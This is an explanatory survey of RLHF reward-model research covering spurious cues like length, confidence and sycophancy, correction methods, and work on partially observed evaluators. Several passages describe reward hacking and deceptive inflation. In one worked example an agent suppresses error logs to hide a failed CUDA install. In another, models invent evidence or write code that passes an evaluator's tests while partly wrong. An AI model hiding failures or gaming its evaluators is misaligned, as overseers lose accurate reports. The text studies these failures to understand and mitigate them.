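The table converts their distances back into approximate correlations. A value of 1 means the learned reward is equivalent to the true one, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

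| Reward model | Correlation on the reward model's training data | Correlation on behaviour during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Food visible | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Food hidden | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Perfect comparisons | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Noisy comparisons | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Smaller network | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Larger network | 0.91 | 0.00 |

Noise and a larger network each made the learned reward look slightly better on familiar behaviour and worse on the behaviour that policy training produced. The differences due to noise are very small, but the larger network's reward had no correlation with the true reward once the policy had changed. These networks had only a few hundred units per layer, so the result does not contradict the finding that much larger imitators of video-game players relied more on the screen. But it shows that extra capacity can make the learned reward worse when the data are narrow.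 Only the feeding task with the largest dataset benefited steadily from larger networks.

When the food was hidden, by contrast, the learned reward was almost unrelated to the true reward even on the training data. Comparing the two rewards could therefore reveal the missing variable before anyone trained a policy, but developers who learn rewards from people's judgments do not have the true reward.

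### Staying close to the data

Because the failing policies had moved away from the reward model's training data, Tien and colleagues tried penalising them for doing so, but performance became worse. They trained a classifier to distinguish the training data from the behaviour that appeared during reinforcement learning, and used it to estimate the divergence between the two. They then subtracted this estimate from the learned reward, weighted by constants from 0.01 to 10. Their explanation for the worse performance is that the policy could now exploit the classifier's errors as well as the reward model's. They had not updated the classifier as the policy changed.

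For language models, developers can calculate the divergence from the probabilities that the two policies give to each answer, so no classifier is necessary. But even an exact penalty does not protect against behaviour that the reference policy already produces. As *CriticHack* notes, the best policy under such a penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat{r}(x, y)/\tau}$$

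Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers contain a fault, and their learned reward is 5τ higher than that of all the others. The odds of a faulty answer then increase by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which raises the share of faulty answers from 1% to 60%.

Another remedy is to collect comparisons of runs from the policy being trained. In a preliminary test, the researchers took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with earlier runs, and updated the reward model and then the policy. After 50 rounds of this, the policy still performed poorly, although the reward model's test error was very low. New comparisons of spinning arms should in principle correct a reward for spinning, so the failure may have come more from how the updates worked than from the idea itself.

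### Calm water and yellow keys

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied the case where developers cannot collect new runs. They built six small grid worlds with deliberate spurious correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and becomes calm when it stops. Good runs go straight to the goal and stop there, so calm water is a sign of success. A policy that learns to value calm water can stand still anywhere instead of going to the goal. In the other three worlds, either the goal is usually in the same place during training or the key the agent has to fetch is usually yellow.

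Runs with low returns made up at most 10% of each dataset, to match real datasets, which often contain few failures. With standard training, the reward model sometimes learned the right goal and sometimes the misleading one, even when only the random starting point differed. In a larger test with 25 training runs per method, standard training failed six times.

Chen and colleagues' own method places runs one at a time in a ranked list, choosing those whose position would be most informative for the reward model. If a new run is better than the fifth on the list, it must also be better than the sixth, so one comparison implies the results of many others. The method failed in two of the 25 training runs. It had the highest average return in five of the six worlds, but the improvement over standard training was statistically significant at the 5% level in only one.

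Standard training also became more reliable with more data. It still sometimes failed with 900 comparisons, but with 1,500 its results varied as little as the ranking method's. The ranking method used 150 randomly chosen pairs and another 150 questions to sort runs, so standard training needed ten times as many pairs, or five times as many questions in total. More data of the same kind can work here because the correlation is imperfect, since the water is also calm when an agent stops in the wrong place.

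### Giving a reason

When the correlation is perfect, the training data contain no such exceptions. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on tasks in which a simulated robot must handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. A standard reward model ranked 98.0% of new pairs correctly, but only 54.0% when the colours were reversed. A version that learned from camera images scored 16.7% with the colours reversed, far below chance, which indicates that it relied mainly on colour.

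Training on a second task in which the larger cube was blue raised the 54.0% only to 60.0%. The model received a description of the task, so it could still use colour by learning to favour red for picking and blue for placing. Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 also made little difference.

Hwang and colleagues then added a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model converts the reason into a vector, ψ. The reward model represents each run as another vector, φ, which the method splits into a part that points in the same direction as ψ and a part at right angles to it:

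$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Training makes the part along the reason account for the preference and pushes the remaining part to give both runs equal reward. Accuracy with reversed colours rose to 82.0%, and to 91.3% with 2,000 comparisons per task. When only a quarter of the comparisons included a reason, accuracy was still 78.3%. These reasons came from the simulation and were always correct, whereas people may give vague or mistaken ones.

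The reasons worked because the reward model's inputs already included the cube's size. For the feeding robot, "because less food was spilled" would identify the right variable, but a reward model whose inputs leave out the food still could not detect spills in new runs.

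## Can misleading cues be removed from language-model reward models?

A chatbot's reward model takes the whole answer as input, including superficial features as well as the content people care about. Length, agreement with the user, and a confident tone often raise the learned reward without making an answer better. Developers have tried to remove the influence of these features by adding training examples, changing how the reward model represents an answer, and subtracting points for the features themselves.

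### How these cues come to predict preferences

Long answers often contain more detail, so people have good reason to prefer them, but a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length itself. It can also learn to reward a confident tone, because people who know an answer usually state it plainly, and a judge who cannot check the facts may have to rely mostly on tone. Hedges such as "I may be wrong, but" make answers longer, so confidence and length are linked.

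Length is also linked to agreement with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to online posts about personal conflicts. Other readers had judged the writer of each post to be at fault. Answers that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post.

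Annotators may prefer an agreeing answer because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that shared mistakes matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, though they did not test this. They also show that only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer affect whether a reward model favours agreement, and that the size of each preference matters as well as its direction. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. Agreeing answers win 54% of all choices, yet under the Bradley–Terry model the average reward is 0.09 higher for corrections.

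Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. As n increased, best-of-n sampling made the chatbot agree more often on those questions and less often on the others.

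The effect also depends on how often the chatbot agreed before training. If agreement raises the learned reward by τ (the strength of the KL penalty), training increases an agreement rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 1% to only 2.7%.

### Two good qualities that usually come together

A reward model can also give too much credit to something people do want. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used answers scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to label pairs of answers. They trained reward models on the texts and labels, without the scores. The training sets differed in how strongly the two qualities correlated. They then tested the models on new pairs with the same correlation as in training and on pairs with a negative correlation.

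| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on familiar data and by 6.7 points on data that reversed the correlation. The 0.6 row is close to ordinary conditions because the correlation across the whole collection is 0.63.

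The wrong weights can go unnoticed when the two qualities are strongly correlated. Suppose a reward model weights them equally, the true weights are a quarter and three quarters, and differences between answers are normally distributed. The model agrees with the true reward on 96% of pairs if the correlation between the qualities is 0.9, but on only 77% if it is −0.5.

The training correlation explains only part of the gap. Even when it was zero, accuracy was nearly five points lower on the reversed data. When one response is better on one quality and worse on the other, the overall difference between the two responses is smaller and probably harder to detect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the further decline as a statistical problem of weak overlap that enough examples would solve.

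### Adding pairs in which only the cue differs

Developers can also add comparisons designed to show that a cue makes no difference. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in the cue, such as the same answer with and without emojis. The developers name one of the two as the winner at random. If m is the difference in learned reward between the two answers, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln \sigma(m) + \ln \sigma(-m)\right], \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

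The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the reward difference m is zero. A reward model that gives the answer with emojis a reward 2 higher has a loss of 1.13, so training pushes it towards giving both answers the same reward.

Several earlier methods take a similar approach. RRM, which Tianqi Liu and colleagues published in 2025, pairs each prompt with answers written for other prompts. These answers are labelled as worse than one that addresses the prompt, even when they are long and well formatted. Kim and colleagues added counterfactual examples to reduce a bias towards length. Both methods keep many of the added pairs, so training takes more compute.

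Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore looked for the ties that help most. A tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers equal reward, and in their simplified model the push from a tie grows with tanh(m/2). Their cheaper method has four steps:

1. Train a model on the ordinary comparisons.
2. Calculate m for every candidate tie.
3. Keep the ties with the largest absolute values of m.
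4. Train a new model on the ordinary comparisons and the selected ties.

They tested it on a language model with a billion parameters, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's implicit reward depends on how much more probable it is under the trained policy than under the reference policy. In one task, the model recommended a hotel. Price, distance and star rating mattered, while seven other details, such as the building's age, were only correlated with good hotels in the training data. In the other task, the safer of two answers was always right and usually contained more emojis. The tests reversed both correlations. In the hotel task, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 ties chosen at random. In the emoji task, the corresponding figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

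Moya and colleagues also state that more comparisons from the same source do not remove reliance on a cue. This can't be true of every model, because unlimited data reduced the false weight to zero in the headings example. It is true when the model can't fully reproduce people's choices from the right features, so the cue still helps predict those choices. The hotel task meets this condition because each hotel's value includes a random amount that none of its listed details explains.

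The method works only if someone can name the cue and change it without changing the quality of the answer. Removing emojis is easy, but shortening an answer without losing anything useful is much harder. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties for natural preference data.

### Separating the cue inside the model

CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, doesn't require anyone to name the cue. A language model first turns the prompt and answer into a vector, h. An encoder then produces two smaller vectors, one for features that should affect the reward and one for everything else. Four parts of the training objective shape this division:

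- The reward depends only on the first vector, which must predict people's preferences.
- A penalty limits how much information the first vector carries about h.
- A second network tries to predict preferences from the other vector, and the encoder learns to make it fail.
- Another network must be able to reconstruct h from the two vectors together, so that the encoder can't simply discard information.

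In one test, the researchers added the opening phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. As a result, when only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred answer 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of each kind of answer. The table shows how accurately the reward models ranked dialogue answers when trained and tested without the phrase, and when trained and tested with it. The last column comes from a separate experiment without the phrase, in which policies learned to solve mathematics problems using each type of reward model.

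| Reward model | Accuracy without the phrase | Accuracy with the phrase | Problems solved by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | 74.0% |

CausalRM had the best result in every column. Its average reward hardly varied with the length of a mathematical solution, whereas the other reward models tended to give higher rewards to shorter solutions. A fixed length penalty would have made that bias worse.

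The researchers call the test with the phrase a test of sycophancy, but using a stock opening is different from agreeing with a mistaken user. It is also unclear why dividing the representation into two vectors should remove the phrase's influence. The second network removes from the other vector whatever predicts preferences, and the phrase does predict them in this training set. Nothing in the data shows that the phrase is irrelevant, so the encoder could just as well put it in the first vector. Much of the benefit may come from the limit on information. InfoRM, which has such a limit but no division into two vectors, lost 4.0 points to the phrase, compared with 11.4 for the standard model.

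InfoRM also shows that a reward model's resistance to one cue is weak evidence of how well the resulting policy will perform. The policy solved 66.9% of the mathematics problems before reinforcement learning but only 48.0% after training with InfoRM, and the learned reward diverged widely from the share of correct answers.

### Subtracting points for the cue

The most direct remedy is to estimate how much a cue adds to the learned reward and subtract that amount. For length, developers can fit a regression of the learned reward on length and other features, then subtract the length term:

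$$\hat{r}_{\text{corrected}} = \hat{r} - g \times \text{length}$$

Here g is the estimated weight on length. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar penalty for agreement with false beliefs, the smallest correction that stops training from making the chatbot more sycophantic. They did not test it, but they report that Papadatos and Freedman had reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. A policy trained against such a measure may find forms of agreement that the measure misses.

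A correction that looks successful on existing answers can still fail when used to choose among new ones. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method by Huang and colleagues that estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on a set of general instructions. But that figure pools answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the new bias was stronger than the original.

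The two results are compatible because difficult prompts tend to get longer answers. A correction can bring the overall correlation to zero by making a bias within each prompt offset the differences between prompts. Best-of-n sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, so the bias affects its choices but the differences between prompts do not. With the corrected rewards, its length-adjusted scores on general instructions fell in two cases and rose in two, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points in one case.

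### Shorter answers that sound more certain

Subtracting points for one cue can also make a policy rely more on another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and demonstrated it with a length penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot by reinforcement learning, using an existing reward model and subtracting λ points from its scores for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They ran the training four times each with λ set to 0, 4 and 8.

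| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The last row gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence is uninformative. Neither accuracy on multiple-choice questions nor the tendency to give in to a user changed significantly. Training without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the decline.

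A likely explanation is that leaving out hedges saves tokens and makes an answer sound more confident. But the experiment does not show that overconfidence made the answers less accurate, since the pressure to be brief could have caused both changes. The researchers also chose the size of the penalty in advance instead of estimating how much the reward model favoured length, so the penalty may have more than cancelled the original bias. The result comes from one small chatbot and one reward model.

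Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible outcomes of a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward:

| Change in true reward | Other misleading cues stay the same | Another misleading cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| No change | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

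The length penalty counts as harmful substitution when factual accuracy stands in for the true reward. The outcome can also depend on the data used to estimate the correction, so the same method may succeed with human judgments and fail with those of an automated judge.

### Why a fixed set of answers cannot show which outcome occurred

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, called the audit distribution. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true reward of every answer in the set is known.

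An example with the same structure as their proof shows why. Suppose the learned reward is

$$\hat{r} = 0.5\,L + b\,C + Q$$

where L is length, C is confidence and Q is quality, and the true reward is Q alone. If these features are normally distributed in the starting chatbot's answers, training raises the average of each feature by its covariance with the learned reward, divided by τ. Now remove the term for length, and let τ and the variance of each feature be 1. Average confidence changes by −0.5 times its correlation with length, and average quality by −0.5 times its own correlation with length. The result therefore depends on which chatbot the developers train:

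| Starting chatbot | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | Successful mitigation |
| B | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | Overcorrection |

The audit answers, their true rewards and their corrected scores are identical in all four cases, so nothing calculated from them can show whether the chatbot in training is A or D.

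The proof shows that an audit score can't guarantee success, but it doesn't show that such scores are useless in practice. Its four cases use normally distributed features, rewards that are weighted sums, single answers instead of conversations, and training that reaches the exact optimum. If the audit answers came from the chatbot about to be trained, they would contain the correlations in the table, but most benchmarks for reward models use a fixed set of answers from elsewhere.

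Lamparth and colleagues also proved that one can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the true reward and the misleading cues in the answers of both optimised policies. This requires a list of the misleading cues, and it must be possible to change each cue while holding the others fixed. The second condition can fail even for simple features, since a very short answer has no room for dozens of exclamation marks. The test compares only averages, so it would miss a chatbot that became overconfident on some questions and equally underconfident on others. It can rule out substitution only among the listed cues.

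In practice, they recommend that anyone who proposes a correction should

- optimise with the corrected reward, by best-of-n sampling or a short training run, starting from at least two chatbots of different origins;
- measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers, whichever cue the correction targets;
- report correctness alongside the usual audit score; and
- report how much the correction changes the overall scale of the rewards, because larger rewards have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty.

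Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none had enough evidence to show success by this standard. Five lowered the true reward in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. Another 12 improved the optimised policy, but their developers had not measured a stated list of other cues. For the remaining 13, nobody had measured how the true reward changed in an optimised policy. None of the 30 studies measured the policy's confidence, although a penalty on length is likely to change it.

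Sycophancy can be measured even for questions with no agreed answer. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) asks a chatbot the same question twice, with the user hinting at opposite answers, and compares how often it gives a particular answer. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so zero means the hints make no difference. On moral judgments, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, which corresponds to giving an answer about 3.3 times as often when the user hints at it as when they hint against it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, a factor of about 1.3.

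### When length stands in for something the model cannot measure

All these remedies work best when the cue has no value of its own. Length often has some, because longer answers can cover more. Suppose a reward model lacks the medical information to detect that an answer about a drug leaves out a dangerous interaction. Longer answers are more likely to mention the interaction, so length gives the model some information about a quality it cannot detect.

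Whether removing length helps depends on how developers use the reward. Suppose length has a correlation of 0.5 with completeness and the reward model has no other information about completeness. If a chatbot writes 16 answers and developers keep the longest, that answer's completeness is on average 0.88 standard deviations above the mean. Removing length from the reward eliminates this gain. But if developers train the chatbot to earn the reward, it can pad its answers. Removing length prevents this, but the reward model still has no information about which answers are complete.

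Lamparth and colleagues write that a correction can lower the true reward either because it is too strong or because it removes real information. Developers can find out which by subtracting different fractions of the length term and seeing how the true reward changes. Adjusting the strength can fix a correction that was too strong, but it generally cannot restore lost information.

The label "misleading" depends on which other features someone has measured. In the classification of outcomes, a feature is spurious if it does not help predict the true reward once the prompt and the other listed features are known. Length may therefore be spurious if the list includes a good measure of completeness. Without that measure, length counts as relevant in the same answers, and a policy's shift towards longer answers does not count as substitution.

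Agreement raises a similar difficulty because users are often right. If 80% of users' stated beliefs are true, a chatbot that cannot check them would be right 80% of the time by always agreeing and 20% of the time by always disagreeing. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose penalizing agreement only when the user's belief is false. Developers can train with this penalty on questions whose answers they know, but on other questions they would first have to find out whether the user is right.

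Labeling two answers as tied also requires this kind of knowledge. If an editor shortens the answer about the drug, unknowingly drops the warning and labels the two versions equally good, the reward model learns that the warning does not matter. Comparisons between short, complete answers and long, incomplete ones could teach it to tell a short answer from an incomplete one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that answers which are both complete and succinct are rare, so developers might have to write them for this purpose. The people judging them would also have to know about the interaction.

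## What does training reward when evaluators see only part of what happened?

An evaluator comparing two answers about a drug may not know that one leaves out a dangerous interaction. Her choice then trains the reward model to favor the answer that looked more complete to her. The same problem arises when an AI agent searches the web or runs commands and the user sees only a summary. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF rewards in such cases.

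In their model, a run s is everything that happened during a task, and its true return G(s) is the sum of the rewards along the way. The evaluator sees only O(s), such as a log file. She forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which gives the probability of each run s′ that might have produced that log. When she compares two logs, she chooses between them according to the Bradley–Terry model, using the returns she expects under this belief. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns the apparent return

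$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

up to a constant. Two runs with the same log have the same apparent return, however much their true returns differ.

The belief can be any probability distribution, so the model covers evaluators who are too trusting or too suspicious. If an evaluator knew which policy had produced the runs and reasoned perfectly, the policy's average apparent return would equal its average true return. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

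### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A policy's average true return is J, and its average apparent return is J_obs. For each run, the evaluator's overestimation is G_obs − G if that is positive and zero otherwise, and her underestimation is G − G_obs if that is positive and zero otherwise. Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ are the averages of these errors over a policy's runs. Lang and colleagues use them to define two faults, each relative to the policy with the highest true return:

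- Deceptive inflation means that a policy has a higher apparent return and that the evaluator overestimates it more.
- Overjustification means that a policy has a lower true return and that the evaluator underestimates it less.

"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the evaluator and does not imply intent. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting reporting past work in detail. The adviser is better informed, but the two have no time left to plan the next steps.

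Suppose that the log depends only on what happened, with no randomness. Let π_obs be a policy with the highest apparent return but not the highest true return, and let π* be a policy with the highest true return but not the highest apparent return. Lang and colleagues prove that π_obs must then show at least one of the two faults. The proof starts from the fact that the gap between apparent and true return consists of the two errors:

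$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

π_obs has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than π*, so the gap between apparent and true return is larger for π_obs. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so π_obs must have more overestimation or less underestimation than π*. The first is called deceptive inflation, and the second is called overjustification. The result also applies to direct preference optimization.

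### Hiding a failed installation

In one of their examples, an agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on the card. The agent earns 1 point for the drivers and 10 for installing CUDA successfully. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails, or 6 if it also hides the failure by suppressing error messages. After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers were installed, as if the agent had stopped there. An evaluator who sees such a log believes with probability h that the agent hid a failure.

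The table gives average returns in two of the settings Lang and colleagues tested. CUDA installs successfully half the time in the first and one time in ten in the second.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return (success 50%, h = 0.5) | Apparent return (success 50%, h = 0.5) | True return (success 10%, h = 0.9) | Apparent return (success 10%, h = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
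| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, a visible failure gives a total of −4. A hidden failure leaves the short log, which the evaluator values at −2, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. Suppressing errors therefore has the highest apparent return, and RLHF learns to do it. This is deceptive inflation. If r is the extra cost of a hidden failure, suppressing errors looks better than normal logging whenever

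$$h < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With r = 1, training would favour normal logging only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a short log hides a failure.

In the second setting the evaluator is that suspicious, but CUDA will probably fail, so the agent should stop. Stopping looks to her like a hidden failure, so training favours an attempt with normal logging, which loses 3.5 points of true return but leaves her nothing to suspect. This behaviour is called overjustification. Standard RLHF would not learn to stop here at any level of suspicion, because an attempt with errors suppressed produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, and so always has a higher apparent return.

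### Proving a success

The second example reverses the problem by hiding success. An agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical calculations. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. A detailed log would prove the success, but the evaluator dislikes reading it. Installing NumPy earns 5 points with the default log and 4 with the detailed one, a failed attempt loses 1, and half of all attempts succeed. The evaluator's trust is the probability she gives to a successful installation when the log doesn't mention NumPy. The returns below leave out the points for Python, which are the same in every row.

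| What the agent does after installing Python | True return | Apparent return, 90% trust | Apparent return, 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries NumPy with the default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Tries NumPy with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the evaluator is trusting, she gives the agent credit for work it hasn't done, so training teaches it to stop without doing the work. If she is distrustful, training favours the detailed log, even though she doesn't want it. The agent that stops meets both definitions. The evaluator underestimates the best policy by 0.25 points on average, but she doesn't underestimate the agent that stops. A policy can therefore meet the formal definition of overjustification without telling the evaluator more.

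Lang and colleagues trained policies on a simulated evaluator's choices. The policies switched from one behaviour to another at the levels of suspicion or trust that the theory predicted, except in four cases in the NumPy example.

### If the learner knew what the evaluator believed

The problem arises partly because the learner wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything. If developers knew the evaluator's belief, they could look for rewards that explain her choices given that belief. In the NumPy example with 10% trust, a log with no mention of NumPy has an apparent return of 0.5. From other runs, whose logs leave no doubt about what happened, the learner can tell that stopping is worth 0. It can then work out the correct value of a silent installation, which is 0.5/0.1, or 5.

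In the CUDA example, knowing the evaluator's belief isn't enough to infer the true values from her choices. A successful installation is worth 10 points and produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, values of −90 with normal logging and 110 with suppressed errors also average 10, so they would lead to exactly the same choices. A policy trained on those values would always suppress errors.

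To state this generally, let Γ be the matrix that adds up rewards for individual states into returns for whole runs, and let B be the matrix that averages those returns under the evaluator's belief. Unlimited comparisons and a correct model of her belief leave every return function of the form

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

equally possible, where c is a constant. The image of Γ, im Γ, contains every return function that some choice of rewards can produce. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change in returns that averages to zero under her belief, whatever she observes. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of these two sets the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the true returns are identifiable up to the constant. Otherwise, some of the remaining return functions may favour a different policy, and Lang and colleagues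 give an example in which the best policy for one of them is even worse than the policy that standard RLHF would learn.

Standard RLHF learned the wrong policy in all four settings from the two examples. Modelling the evaluator's belief led to the best policy in three of them, but in the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, the policy still suppressed errors. The theory leaves an ambiguity in the other CUDA setting too, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck.

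These tests gave the learner the simulated evaluator's exact belief. If there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the returns, but the tolerable error can be small. In the NumPy example, a learner that assumed 20% trust when the truth was 10% would value a silent installation at 2.5 points, less than the 4 for a detailed log, so the policy would choose the detailed log again. Real evaluators also don't hold beliefs about every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them, or mixing in some costly judgments from people who see everything.

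### When the objective leaves a quality out

The evaluators in these examples guessed at what the log did not show. If an evaluator's guess about some quality is the same for every answer, that quality has no effect on the learned reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a system optimises an objective that omits such a quality. In its example, the designers of a recommendation service care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the objective.

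In the model, people's utility increases with every attribute, and the objective increases with every attribute it includes. Resources are limited, so the possible states are those with C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute. All three functions are continuous, and each attribute has a minimum. If optimisation converges to a state, every attribute the objective omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included one.

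Suppose an answer has two attributes, clarity a and correctness b. Neither can be negative, people's utility is a + b, and the resource limit is a² + b² ≤ 100. The objective includes only clarity, and the system starts with a = 2.8 and b = 9.6, so utility is 12.4. As the system increases clarity along the limit, utility rises to 14.1, when both attributes are 7.07, then falls to 10, when a = 10 and b = 0. Developers who measured utility only during the rise would have seen only improvement. If the system started at a = b = 1, utility would still end higher than its initial value of 2, so driving an attribute to its minimum doesn't always leave people worse off.

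Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the exact condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that much utility must be closed and bounded. The system then ends below any given level of utility if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. Suppose the limit is eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 2 and the system starts at a = b = 0. Clarity cannot exceed 0.69, but if correctness can fall to −10, utility ends at about −9.3. By contrast, with a limit of a + b ≤ 10, a system that started at the limit would leave utility unchanged, because each point of clarity gained would reduce correctness by exactly one point. The results also depend on competition for resources, so they would not apply if checking the facts also made answers clearer.

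### Do trained models mislead real people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested human evaluators with limited time. One language model with 7 billion parameters read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, who could consult the story, had three minutes to judge each answer. Another model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

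The researchers trained the story model separately with two reward models, one fitted to judgments of similar arguments and one fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The last column of the table shows the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, on problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

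| Task | Outputs approved | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The outputs were correct hardly more often than before. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The story models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests even when partly wrong.

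*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the models, like the evaluators, had too little information. During training, the story model received only the beginning of each story, which in 86–88% of cases was not enough to determine the answer. The reward models did not receive the story at all. Neither could learn to favour correct answers, but the reward models could still favour arguments that sounded convincing. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

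Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the complete stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explained most of the improvement. They did not repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward model. Wen and colleagues defend the setup in a reply published with the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, arguing that many developers have to shorten texts and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source.

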